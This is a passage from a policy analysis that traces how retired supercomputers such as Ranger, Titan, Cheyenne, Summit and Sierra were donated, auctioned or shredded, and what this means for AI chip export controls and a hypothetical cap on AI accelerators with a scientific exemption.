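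South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing used its 20 racks to start a programme that continues today as the HPC Ecosystems Project. It was first meant to prepare African countries for the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope that will produce more data than anyone can store. Johnston, Timm and colleagues report in *Ten years of the HPC Ecosystems Project* that it had placed 35 systems in 11 countries by the end of 2023. Eleven came from Ranger, 15 from a later Texas machine called Stampede, seven from the South African centre's own retired cluster and two from Cambridge University.

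Stampede had accelerators, Intel Xeon Phis, and some of them also went to Africa. They would matter little to a cap on AI chips. TACC rates each at about one teraflop at 64 bits, which gives a TPP of about 64, compared with 2,000 for one of Summit's V100s. A small African site typically received half a rack of 20 nodes. With one Xeon Phi in each node, the half rack would have a lower total TPP than a single V100.

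South Africa's science ministry and the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, funded the project. Johnston and colleagues do not say who paid to ship Ranger from Texas. From 2016 the South African centre also bought each new site a management and storage server, because the donated racks could not work without one. Shipping was still an obstacle in May 2026, when the project's leader, Bryan Johnston, told an astronomy meeting that hardware from Stampede2, Stampede's successor, was available in Texas but that the project needed money to ship the container (Johnston 2026, *HPC Ecosystems Project*).

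### What still ran, and who kept count

Many of the donated machines sat idle at first. In about 2018, only six of the 15 systems delivered so far were working. Three of those were among the nine at sites that had installed the South African centre's software, and three were among the five at sites that had put together their own. The remaining site had installed nothing. The centre's software lacked drivers for Ranger's network hardware, customs delays could last months or years, and some universities lost newly trained staff to better-paid jobs. Some sites had applied mostly because the hardware was free, and several had few researchers who wanted to use it.

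Later sites had more help and better software, and some of the oldest hardware came back into use. Sol Plaatje University in South Africa had 41 of 48 Ranger nodes online in 2026, according to HPC Ecosystems Project's *Bringing old giants back to life* (2026). Its staff rebuilt network drivers and changed how the nodes start up, so that each could run a current operating system without running out of memory. The racks had been dormant before that, so the chips had not run continuously, but they still worked 18 years after Ranger opened. The 41 nodes have a combined peak of about 6 teraflops at 64 bits, less than one V100.

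The same year, the project delivered a Stampede cluster to the University of Mpumalanga. Staff assembled and tested it at the national centre before sending it (HPC Ecosystems Project's *The successful delivery and commissioning of the Stampede 1 OpenHPC Cluster* (2026)), which avoided much of the delay that earlier sites had.

A regulator could learn from these programmes which institution received a system, but not much about individual parts. TACC describes its later transfers as long-term loans under a memorandum of understanding, in which the borrower promises to report "progress and success stories" from time to time. It elsewhere calls the Ranger racks donations. TACC could in principle demand an inventory of the racks only if they were loans, since it has no claim on gifts. Even then, it has no staff to spare for retired machines, and it warns borrowers that they will have to manage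 without its help.

The South African project's leaders write that they urgently need better auditing and reporting from sites, and that they have "no reasonable recourse" against one that does not cooperate. They also worry that a growing supply of old machines will end up moving rich countries' electronic waste to Africa. A good deal of trust and an occasional site visit may be enough for donors, but a regime that had to account for exempt chips would need more, especially as the hardware may not be kept at the recipient's own site. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas took 20 Stampede racks to see whether supercomputing could help its work, but lacked the space and had to house them with another organisation.

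### Cray takes Titan back

Titan was far harder to give away. Cray built it for Oak Ridge, where it opened in 2012 as the world's fastest computer, with a peak speed of 27 petaflops. It was still the twelfth fastest when staff switched it off in August 2019. Oak Ridge needed the room for Frontier, which was expected to be 50 times faster.

Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise had just bought, was responsible for the removal under its Take-Back Program. When a customer decided to retire a Cray, the company's on-site engineers planned the removal with colleagues in Wisconsin, and a Cray team then dismantled the machine. Craig Webb, who oversaw the programme, said that recycling had replaced the older practice of simply destroying the machines. Long before, a customer in India had buried a Cray.

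The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which ran Titan, published a detailed account of the work:

1. An outside firm spent three days drawing more than 10,000 pounds of refrigerant into about 50 storage cylinders.
2. Workers disconnected the power, shut off the chilled water and cut the cables under the floor.
3. They took the heat exchangers off the tops of the 200 cabinets so that the cabinets would fit through the doors.
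4. Over 23 days, eight Cray employees moved 430,000 pounds of equipment to the loading dock and packed it on pallets and in crates.
5. Fifteen trucks drove it nearly 1,000 miles to Dallas, to a plant owned by Regency Technologies, a recycler that handled all of Cray's American hardware.

At the plant, workers took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the pieces by material. Steel, aluminium and copper went to metal processors, and the plastic was recycled separately. Machines shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs so that Regency could recover their precious metals. Refiners bought the gold and platinum, which earned the sellers a small profit. Regency sold the memory for reuse. Cray sent some of the GPUs as spares to another of its supercomputers, the last large one of an earlier model that had GPUs. The account doesn't include the number of spares or the name of the machine.

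Oak Ridge tracked the GPUs much more closely while they were in service. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed how long they lasted, and the laboratory published the underlying history. Such an analysis requires knowing when each unit entered service and when it failed or was removed, so the laboratory held something close to the record that lifecycle tracking would need, up to the shutdown. After that, the only public information about what happened to the chips is one manager's remark that "some" were spares and a description of how the rest were shredded. Regency treats its methods as confidential, so a regulator would have needed a right to inspect the plant.

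### Why Cray shredded the GPUs

Webb gave two reasons for not reselling the GPUs. Cray had mounted them in custom packaging, which made them hard to use in anyone else's computer, and removing each one would have taken more labour than the chip was worth. The ordinary processors had no resale value.

The GPUs may not have been very attractive to buyers anyway. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that they had already been through three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assemblies and one on their circuit boards. They also lacked fast 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rated this model at just under 4 teraflops at 32 bits, so all 18,688 together would come to about 75 H100-equivalents at best, compared with about 3,500 for Summit. Webb mentioned neither point, but a buyer in 2019 would probably have noticed both.

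Oak Ridge's account cites no rule that required shredding the processors or GPUs, and the reasons it gives are financial. The sale of the memory supports this, because the memory came from the same plant and had been used for the same research for as many years, but it had a willing buyer. Nothing in the account suggests that Cray would have shredded the GPUs if they had fetched a good price. The account also omits whether Oak Ridge first offered Titan to other federal agencies, as the department's disposal rules generally require.

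### Why nobody took the whole machine

Moving Titan intact would have involved different costs, some of them specific to its design. It needed three cooling systems at once (refrigerant, chilled water and air conditioning), and a new owner would have had to build and run all of them. Newer supercomputers were simpler to cool. Cray had also chosen custom GPU packaging for this line of machines.

Few institutions have the power supply for a machine the size of Titan, which drew 4 to 6 megawatts on average. At the price Jacobson gave for New Mexico, the electricity alone would have cost $4 million to $6 million a year. Skilled removal and reinstallation also cost money. Jeff Broughton, who managed operations at the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, California, told Route Fifty that this could cost as much as $400,000 for Hopper, a retired Cray that his centre had been unable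 to trade in because its parts did not suit newer models.

People often asked Oak Ridge why it did not split Titan up to avoid the power problem. Stephen McNally, the operations manager, said in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A long-running supercomputer with tremendous impact* that powering and cooling even parts of the machine was not worth the cost to a university. Paul Abston, who also found new owners for Oak Ridge's old tape libraries, said that anyone who wanted five cabinets of Titan could probably buy one cabinet of new equipment to do the same work.

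That argument holds for most old hardware, since newer chips do more work for each watt. Jacobson estimated that replacing a four-year-old system typically doubled its speed for half to two-thirds of the power. But the argument only applies to owners who can buy newer equipment. Most of the African universities that took Ranger's racks could not, and they accepted slow, inefficient machines because the alternative was often no cluster at all. An AI company facing a strict production cap would be in a similar position, but with far more money for electricity and the labour of removing chips. Custom packaging would still be an obstacle, though a company willing to pay enough could overcome it.

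### Drives are shredded for their data

Laboratories have been much stricter with storage drives than with processors. Unlike a processor or ordinary memory chip, a drive keeps its data when the power goes off. Jacobson told Route Fifty that PRObE could "never receive any storage" when it took in old clusters, because the government considered drives a security risk. Carnegie Mellon therefore bought more than 400 disks for the servers it borrowed. Processors, memory and circuit boards could go to a new owner if somebody argued for it.

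This applies even where nothing is secret. Broughton's centre held no high-security data but sent its disks away for grinding out of "an abundance of caution". Oak Ridge did the same with Alpine, the storage system that served Summit. In Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Retiring and shredding the Alpine storage system* (2024), Abston explained that the data was unclassified but belonged to the researchers who had used the machine, and that the laboratory had a responsibility to protect it. He did not cite a regulation, though the department's disposal rules do require staff to erase data before equipment leaves.

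Alpine had 32,494 drives. Workers pulled each one out by hand and put it in a locked bin, then took the bins to a secure place where a contractor fed the drives into a mobile shredder. The job, which included about 10,000 drives from other systems, took less than two months. In 2019 the laboratory's own staff had needed nine months for about 20,000 drives from an older storage system, at substantially higher cost. Oak Ridge sells the scrap metal and keeps the money. The savings helped it make the case for buying its own shredder.

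Processors are normally shredded for security reasons only when they come from a classified machine. Los Alamos told Ars Technica (2013) that it would shred most of Roadrunner's hardware because the machine had run classified calculations for years. Titan's GPUs and Roadrunner's hardware were therefore destroyed for unrelated reasons. Los Alamos would have shredded Roadrunner's hardware even if its chips had become valuable.

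A cap on AI chips would reverse these priorities, since the destination of the accelerators would matter a great deal and the data on the drives would not. The methods used to destroy drives would work fairly well on GPUs. The Alpine contractor could shred a drive every ten seconds, or up to 3,500 a day. At that rate, shredding Titan's 18,688 GPUs would take under six days, although a bulky assembly might need a larger machine. Most of the work would be removing the GPUs and checking each serial number against a list before shredding.

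## 2022 to 2026: Export controls and AI demand give used chips a market

In 2019 nobody thought Titan's GPUs were worth the labour of removing them for resale. The V100s used in the next generation of supercomputers have buyers, including hobbyists who run AI models at home. Newer accelerators are worth far more, and since 2022 US law has restricted where their owners may send them.

### How US law classifies a chip

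The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, began to regulate AI accelerators as a class on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created one category for fast chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them. Exporting these goods to China, re-exporting them there from a third country or transferring them inside China required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. Slower chips went into a lower category, 3A991.p, which required a licence only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

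A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the calculations and extended the licence requirement to more countries. The full text of the category appears in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau amended its rules again in November 2026, but the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the amendments, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds.

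The text uses two measures. One is TPP, and the other is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
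| 3A090.b | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

If a chip works at several precisions, its TPP is the highest of its scores. A V100 scores 499 at 64 bits, 502 at 32 bits and 125 × 16 = 2,000 at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,000. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Nvidia's published chip areas are 815 square millimetres for the V100, 826 for the A100 and 814 for the H100, which gives these results:

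| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, server module | 125 | 2,000 | 2.5 | below 3A090 |
| V100, plug-in card | 112 | 1,792 | 2.2 | below 3A090 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

The V100 is fast enough to meet the 1,600 threshold, and it stays out of 3A090 only because it is large for its speed. The server module would be covered if its area were 625 square millimetres or less. The density test therefore tends to exempt older chips, because older factories fitted fewer transistors into the same space. The A100 gets no such benefit, because its TPP alone puts it in the upper tier, where it will stay until officials raise the threshold.

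A commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms might refuse lawful sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed, but a university property office could also have trouble understanding the rule. Dealers' listings generally give a chip's memory and connectors but not its area, and nobody can tell whether a V100 needs a licence without knowing its area.

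### Selling a V100 or an A100 abroad

An American owner can generally sell a V100 to a buyer in China without a licence. The seller still has to check the lists of banned buyers and prohibited uses, and since 2022 those uses have included supplying certain goods for a Chinese supercomputer. Separate limits on complete computers, successors to the one that applied to Sandia's Paragon, may also cover a rack sold whole.

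An A100 or H100 is much harder to sell abroad. The owner needs a licence to send one to any country on three official lists, one of which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Sales there to American-owned companies need no licence if the seller reports them. A separate licence rule covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties, according to Holland & Knight. The licence requirement also applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains.

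Since January 2026 the bureau has considered some applications to export chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Those limits are roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100, and both the A100 and H100 fall under them. However, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the policy covers only exports from the United States. Officials still presume refusal for chips that come from a third country or change hands inside China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A European university with old A100s would gain nothing from the change, and an American one with a few dozen might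 find the testing too expensive.

The Energy Department uses the same thresholds to help decide which surplus property is high-risk. A laboratory retiring A100s would have to do the full security review, but one retiring loose V100s probably would not, since they can be exported almost anywhere without a licence.

### Obligations that continue after the sale

The November 2026 rule also covers data centres that rent out computing time. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Twelve million TPP is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s.

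The obligation stays with the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to later transfers, to holders who had no part in the original export, and to a data centre that starts serving such customers years after it bought its chips. A scientific exemption would need a similar continuing duty if it were meant to end when a chip changes use.

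Officials have also given sellers less reason to avoid asking questions. Sandia could sell the Paragon while knowing little about EHI, because the law depended on what the laboratory knew. Under the new rule, an exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Enforcement still depends on what each holder finds out, and a holder who sells to a careless buyer may never learn what happened next.

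A laboratory that kept its exempt machine and rented time on it to an AI company would weaken the cap as much as one that sold the hardware. Tracking only the chips' locations would not reveal this, because the chips would not have moved.

The data-centre rule does not apply to V100s, because it covers only chips in 3A090 and related categories. Summit's V100s total about 55 million TPP, more than four times the threshold. Someone outside the United States could in principle assemble that many and rent them to Chinese companies without a licence under this rule. Regulators enforcing a cap would have to decide whether to count many weak chips as one strong one, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty adds up the chips at a site.

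### What a used V100 costs

Nvidia sold the V100 as a card that plugs into an ordinary computer's PCIe expansion slot, and as a module called SXM2 that lies flat on a server's circuit board. Ordinary computers have no socket for the module. Summit used the faster SXM2 modules. Tübingen ML Cloud's *V100* (2026), a page in a German university's guide to its computing service, lists 125 teraflops for the module and 112 for the card.

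Hobbyists have found a way around this. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* describes a YouTuber who bought a 16-gigabyte module for $100 and, for another $100, an adapter that turns it into a card. A 3D-printed cooling duct replaces the airflow of a server. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s V100, An 8-Year Old GPU, Now Sells for $100* reports that the converted chip outperformed modern consumer cards at running language models. Its fast memory probably explains much of that, because a chip running a language model spends much of its time reading the model from memory, and a V100 can read about 900 gigabytes a second.

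Unlike the custom packaging of Titan's GPUs, the V100's packaging turned out to be a problem that buyers could solve with a $100 adapter. The adapter was available because many buyers wanted the same one and someone could make money supplying it.

Dealers in used server parts serve a different market. PC Server & Parts' *NVIDIA Tesla V100 SXM2 32GB Graphics Accelerator* is a listing for a single module, while ServerPartDeals' *NVIDIA/HP Tesla V100 PG500-216 32GB HBM2 PCIe 3.0 x16* invites bulk orders of 60 or more cards. BuyDirectNY's *NVIDIA Tesla V100 32GB PCIe Refurbished AI Accelerator* and IT Creations' *NVIDIA TESLA V100 VOLTA GPU ACCELERATOR 16GB HBM2* also offer cards, and IT Creations' *NVIDIA TESLA V100S PCIE VOLTA GPU ACCELERATOR 32GB HBM2* offers a slightly faster version. Whole servers are for sale as well. The seller behind eBay's *Inspur NF5288M5 GPU Server 8x Nvidia V100 32GB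 SXM2* had more than ten of them in California. Their asking prices were:

| Item | Seller | Date | Asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB module | eBay sellers, per Wccftech | 2026 | about $100 |
| 32 GB module | PC Server & Parts | August 2026 | $899.99 (out of stock) |
| Server with eight 32 GB modules | eBay | November 2025 | $6,249 |
| 32 GB card, refurbished | ServerPartDeals | June 2026 | $779 (out of stock) |
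| 32 GB card, refurbished | BuyDirectNY | June 2026 | $3,448.85 |
| 16 GB card | IT Creations | June 2026 | $1,818.90 |
| 32 GB V100S card | IT Creations | April 2026 | $8,937 |

The highest prices are the least reliable guide to the market. IT Creations had one of each of its cards in stock, and the one listed at $8,937 may simply not have sold at that price. Someone who needs an identical replacement for a failed card in a working server might also pay far more than a hobbyist. The eBay server is probably a better guide, at $781 per accelerator including the rest of the machine.

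For comparison, the server maker Supermicro listed a new H100 card in its online store at $27,295.40 before a discount. Eight V100s have a combined TPP of 16,000, slightly more than one H100, so the used server offered about the same nominal speed for less than a quarter of the price.

The older V100s use more electricity, but the extra cost would take about ten years to cancel the $21,000 saving on the purchase. Eight V100 modules draw up to 2,400 watts, and the H100 card draws 350. At about $1 per watt per year, the New Mexico price that Jacobson gave, the V100s would cost roughly $2,050 a year more to run. This calculation favours the H100, because it uses the faster H100 module's speed for the card and leaves out the computer that the card needs.

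AI companies have other reasons not to fill data centres with V100s. Eight V100s take up more space than one H100, spend time exchanging data, and need more people to keep them running. The H100 can also calculate in 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles its speed on work that doesn't need higher precision. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article warns that current software will support the V100 for only a limited time. These drawbacks matter much less to a buyer who cannot get an H100.

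### No sign of supercomputer parts

None of the listings identifies a chip's previous owner, and there is no evidence that any of the chips came from a public supercomputer. The eBay server could not have been part of Summit, because it has Intel processors and Summit used IBM ones. The $100 modules are the same type, with the same amount of memory, as most of Summit's, but commercial data centres also bought large numbers of them.

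The listings would not show whether any of the chips came from a laboratory. Dealers publish part numbers, which identify only the model, and a buyer would need the serial number to trace an individual chip. A regulator with a list of exempt serial numbers could check a dealer's stock, but only by asking for records that dealers have no reason to publish and may not keep.

### Used and diverted chips in China

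Diversion cases mostly involve A100s and newer chips, as expected, since a V100 seldom needs a licence. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China illegally. It said that 400 A100s had arrived and that agents had stopped further shipments of H100s and H200s. Those A100s have about as much computing power as 126 H100s. The next month the department announced a guilty plea in a Texas case over H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, some of which never left the country. At Supermicro's price, $160 million would buy just under 6,000 H100s, which together have more computing power than all of Summit. Prosecutors did not claim in either case that the chips came from a public laboratory.

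Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China. One owner said his firm repaired up to 500 a month. His figure is hard to check, but that many repairs would require a large stock of restricted chips already in the country. Repairs also make chips harder to track, since a technician can combine parts from two broken modules into one working module whose parts have different histories.

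Trade figures are weaker evidence. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips after the controls began, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article, written by lawyers, suggests that some of the chips may have gone on to China, but notes that Chinese companies could more easily rent them in those countries. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. Morrison Foerster calls several of the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Import figures alone cannot show how much of the increase was smuggling, and some of it may have been ordinary commerce.

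Officials have focused more on enforcement since 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), so a rise in prosecutions might reflect more investigation rather than more smuggling. Still, the cases show that buyers will pay for restricted chips and take legal risks to get them, even though newer models are on sale elsewhere. Location checks built into chips, one proposed response, would not affect hardware that laboratories already own.

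### How quickly old chips lose their value

If Anyone Builds It assumes that AI chips last only a few years, and prices give this some support. A V100 cost more than $10,000 new, according to Wccftech, and a 16-gigabyte module cost about $100 eight years later, a fall of about 44 percent a year. The $1,818.90 card implies a fall of only 19 percent a year, which may be too low because that figure is an asking price.

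Accounting gives a different picture. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, in equal yearly amounts. This table compares a six-year write-off with the two rates, assuming that each stays constant:

| Age | Six-year write-off | 19 percent a year | 44 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50 percent left | 53 percent | 18 percent |
| 6 years | nothing left | 28 percent | 3 percent |

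If prices fell at the faster rate, a chip's book value is too high for most of its working life. If they fell at the slower rate, its book value is about right after three years, but later reaches zero when a buyer would still pay more than a quarter of the original price. Actual prices probably fell unevenly, dropping as new models arrived and perhaps recovering when AI demand rose.

Neither measure shows how long a chip can keep working. A V100 performs as many calculations a second as it did in 2017, and Tübingen ML Cloud still had a page for it in July 2026. The price fell mainly because buyers could get better chips, and a production cap would make better chips harder to get.

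A cap could greatly increase the incentive to sell. At $100 each, the 27,648 V100s in a machine the size of Summit would bring in about $2.8 million, before the cost of removing them. That is a small sum for a national laboratory, and selling so many at once would lower the price. If a cap raised the V100's price per unit of TPP to that of an H100 at Supermicro's original price, each V100 would sell for about $3,450 and the whole set for about $95 million. The real figure would be lower, because V100s cost more to run and are harder to use. Even a tenth of $95 million would give a laboratory much more reason to sell than Oak Ridge had when it retired Titan.

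## 2023 to 2026: Cheyenne auctioned, Summit and Sierra retired

Between the end of 2023 and the autumn of 2025, three of the best-known American supercomputers shut down. Cheyenne, a climate research machine in Wyoming, had no accelerators, and the government sold it at a public auction. Summit and Sierra had almost 45,000 V100s between them. The chips from Sierra, a weapons research machine in California, were reportedly shredded. We found no public account of what happened to Summit's.

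### Cheyenne sells for $480,085

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a weather and climate institute with funding from the National Science Foundation, ran Cheyenne from January 2017 to the end of 2023. NCAR's record of the machine, *HPE SGI ICE XA*, lists 4,032 nodes with two ordinary Intel processors each, and a peak speed of 5.34 petaflops. NCAR planned to replace Cheyenne after five years, but the pandemic delayed parts for its successor, so about 20 engineers kept it running for two more years.

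GSA then put the machine on its auction site. Data Center Dynamics reported that 27 bidders took part. The winner, whose name GSA did not publish, paid $480,085 in May 2024. Alfonso Maruccia compares that with a development cost of $25 million to $35 million (TechSpot, *Cheyenne supercomputer sold to the highest bidder for $480,000*). However, Data Center Dynamics gives that range as the price of Cheyenne's predecessor, Yellowstone, and lists Cheyenne's own price as unknown. If Cheyenne cost about the same as Yellowstone, the buyer paid between 1.4 and 1.9 percent of the original price. EHI had paid about a third of one percent of the original price for Sandia's Paragon.

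The couplings that let technicians detach Cheyenne's water-cooling hoses had begun to spray water. NCAR's staff decided that fixing them in the last six months would be more expensive and lose more running time than tolerating some failures. About 1 percent of the nodes (roughly 40) failed in that period, mostly because of bad memory modules, and staff left them unrepaired. GSA thought the system could be repaired but warned that much of it was custom equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government puts retired Cheyenne supercomputer up for auction*.

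Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* gives these faults as the reason for the sale. NCAR's record suggests a simpler reason, that Cheyenne's successor was finally ready.

GSA sold Cheyenne "as is" and required the buyer to hire professional movers, who had to wear protective equipment and move the racks from the building onto trucks. The weights in heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* add up to about 43 tonnes for the 28 computing racks, 14 cooling racks and smaller units. The price did not include the 32 petabytes of disk storage, the water pipes or the network cables between racks, but technicians removed, labeled and boxed the short cables inside each cell in case the buyer wanted to rebuild the machine.

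heise online expected that nobody would. A new owner would need a data centre with water cooling, because each rack packs 288 processors into a little over a tonne of equipment and could hardly be converted to air. Selling the parts was more realistic. Tom's Hardware estimated that the processors and memory might bring about $700,000 in all, assuming that everything worked. That would leave around $220,000 to pay the movers and the people who pulled out 8,064 processors, and selling so many of one model at once would probably lower the price. A buyer could make money this way, but less than the headline figures suggest.

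No report has since turned up of who bought Cheyenne or where its parts went. GSA must know whom it sold to, so a regulator with the right powers could identify the first buyer. Tracing the parts further would depend on the buyer's own records, as it would have with EHI.

A cap on AI accelerators would not have covered any of Cheyenne's chips. It could cover those in the next sale from the same building, because Cheyenne's successor, Derecho, has 328 Nvidia A100s, according to heise online. Together they equal about 103 H100s, more than six times what an owner could run without monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. They would also attract different bidders. In October 2026 a hardware reseller, Core 4 Solutions, asked $59.7 million on eBay for 9,600 used A100s and their servers, or about $6,200 per accelerator. At that price, Derecho's A100s would sell for about $2 million,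 four times what Cheyenne sold for.

The eBay price deserves some caution because the listing, which offered free ground shipping for 300 racks, ended without a confirmed sale, according to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*. The chips reportedly came from a decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer, and nothing links them to a public laboratory.

### Summit's disks and GPUs

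Summit was open to users until 15 November 2024, and most of its hardware still worked when Oak Ridge retired it. Abraham, Abston and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* that Summit was available for 98.9 percent of its scheduled hours that year. The average time between failures fell from 4,205 hours to 2,351, but they attribute this to an unstable new storage system.

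Oak Ridge has reported that the 32,494 drives in Alpine, Summit's storage system, were shredded, and that the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility planned to turn Alpine's replacement, Alpine2, into slower storage for data that researchers seldom need. Abraham and colleagues also report that staff cut Summit's power and removed its water supply, and that dismantling would start in early 2025.

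They don't mention where the 27,648 GPUs would go. Their review of risks treats the dismantling only as a workplace safety issue, because workers would be moving large equipment through hallways. The other major risks it lists for 2025 are cyberattacks and the mishandling of export-controlled information, which at a computing centre mainly means users' data.

Titan's removal was much better documented than Summit's. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) came out five months after Titan shut down and covered its disposal, from the refrigerant to the recycler's plant in Dallas. Two years after Summit's shutdown, no similar account has turned up. A later annual assessment might include one, but in July 2026 the newest on the facility's *Center Reports* page was for 2024.

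The lack of a public account may mean only that nobody wrote about Summit's disposal. Oak Ridge almost certainly knows what happened to the machine, because the Energy Department's property rules require a disposal reference for each accountable item. The contract with IBM, which built Summit, probably settles who had the right to take it away. IBM may have taken it back, a broker may have bought it, or a recycler may have shredded it, as Regency did Titan. Which of these happened matters a lot for leakage because Summit's GPUs have nearly fifty times the computing power of Titan's.

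Under a scientific exemption, a regulator could not rely on laboratories to publish this information. The public can find out more about Summit's disks than about its accelerators, even though Oak Ridge is unusually open about its machines.

### Sierra is shredded

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear weapons, and from 2018 it used the Sierra supercomputer to assess them by simulation instead of underground tests. According to the laboratory's *Sierra*, the machine had 4,320 compute nodes with four V100 GPUs each, or 17,280 in total, and a peak speed of about 125 petaflops. At 16-bit precision, the GPUs are equivalent to about 2,200 H100s.

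In a short slide presentation, Elsa Gonsiorowski of the laboratory's computing centre told users that Sierra, its sister Lassen and a third machine, RZAnsel, had been retired. She told them to move their data before the file systems went offline on 3 November (Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*).

According to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which relays a WIRED report, workers then shredded Sierra's boards and processors and ground its flash memory to powder because the machine had handled classified nuclear data. No statement from Livermore about the destruction has turned up, but the account is still believable because Los Alamos gave the same reason for shredding Roadrunner. The shredded processors presumably included the V100s, though SlashGear does not give a count.

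Flash memory keeps its data without power, as a disk drive does, so there is an obvious reason to shred it. The case for shredding a GPU is weaker, but a weapons laboratory might still prefer destroying the whole board to proving that every small component on it holds no data.

Summit and Sierra used the same model of GPU, so an export official or cap regulator judging by speed would have put their chips in the same category. Sierra was reportedly shredded because of the work it had done, not because of what a buyer could do with its chips. A classified machine's accelerators would therefore probably never leak under a scientific exemption, even if the regime had no rule about resale.

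As with Roadrunner, a higher price probably wouldn't change this. Sierra's V100s were worth about $1.7 million at $100 each, a small loss for a weapons laboratory, and would be worth about $60 million at the $3,450 that a strict cap might produce. A regulator would find the destruction hard to check, though. Shredded metal has no readable serial numbers, and a weapons laboratory is unlikely to let foreign inspectors watch, so the regulator might have to accept the government's word.

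Lassen did unclassified work, so the reason for shredding Sierra would not apply to it. Livermore could have offered Lassen's GPUs to another laboratory or a university, or returned them to IBM. No account of what Livermore did with them has turned up, although its property office should have one.

Gonsiorowski also announced a small new cluster called Matrix, with 112 H100s in 28 nodes. At 16-bit precision, it is about as fast as 221 nodes of Sierra. A laboratory that can buy machines like that has little reason to keep V100s. Under a production cap with a scientific exemption, laboratories could keep buying new accelerators while AI companies could not. The laboratories would therefore retire their old accelerators at the usual pace while outside demand for them rose. Without the exemption, laboratories would probably run their machines longer, and fewer used chips would reach the market.

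### Who holds the disposal rights

Livermore had security reasons for the way it disposed of Sierra, and GSA sold Cheyenne under the rules for federal surplus. The company that built a machine often decides what happens to it. Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, told ITPro that for big systems "the disposal rights vest with the provider of the system" (ITPro's *The long goodnight*).

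The laboratory agrees to this when it buys the machine because the supplier, expecting to recover something from the used parts, charges less at the start. For example, if a supplier expected Summit's V100s to sell for $2.8 million after six years and wanted a return of 8 percent a year, the future resale would be worth about $1.8 million on the day of purchase. If the supplier expected a cap to raise the resale value to $95 million, the resale would be worth about $60 million on that day.

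A laboratory with a fixed budget would find it hard to turn down a discount of that size. By accepting, it would give up control over the chips' disposal years before anyone thought about retiring the machine, so a resale rule that applied only to the exempt laboratory would have no effect. The rule would have to bind the supplier as well, preferably through the original contract.

Parsons says an owner that keeps the rights can use an ordinary computer recycling service or sell to the finance arm of a large maker such as HPE or Dell. The maker recycles the hardware, resells it, or keeps it as spares for other systems of the same age. Cray similarly sent some of Titan's GPUs to another customer.

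Parsons describes what is normal in his experience and gives no count of contracts. The American cases only partly match his account. Cray was responsible for removing Titan, but the government auctioned Cheyenne, and Summit's contract terms are unclear. To learn how common supplier rights are, a regulator would have to collect the contracts.

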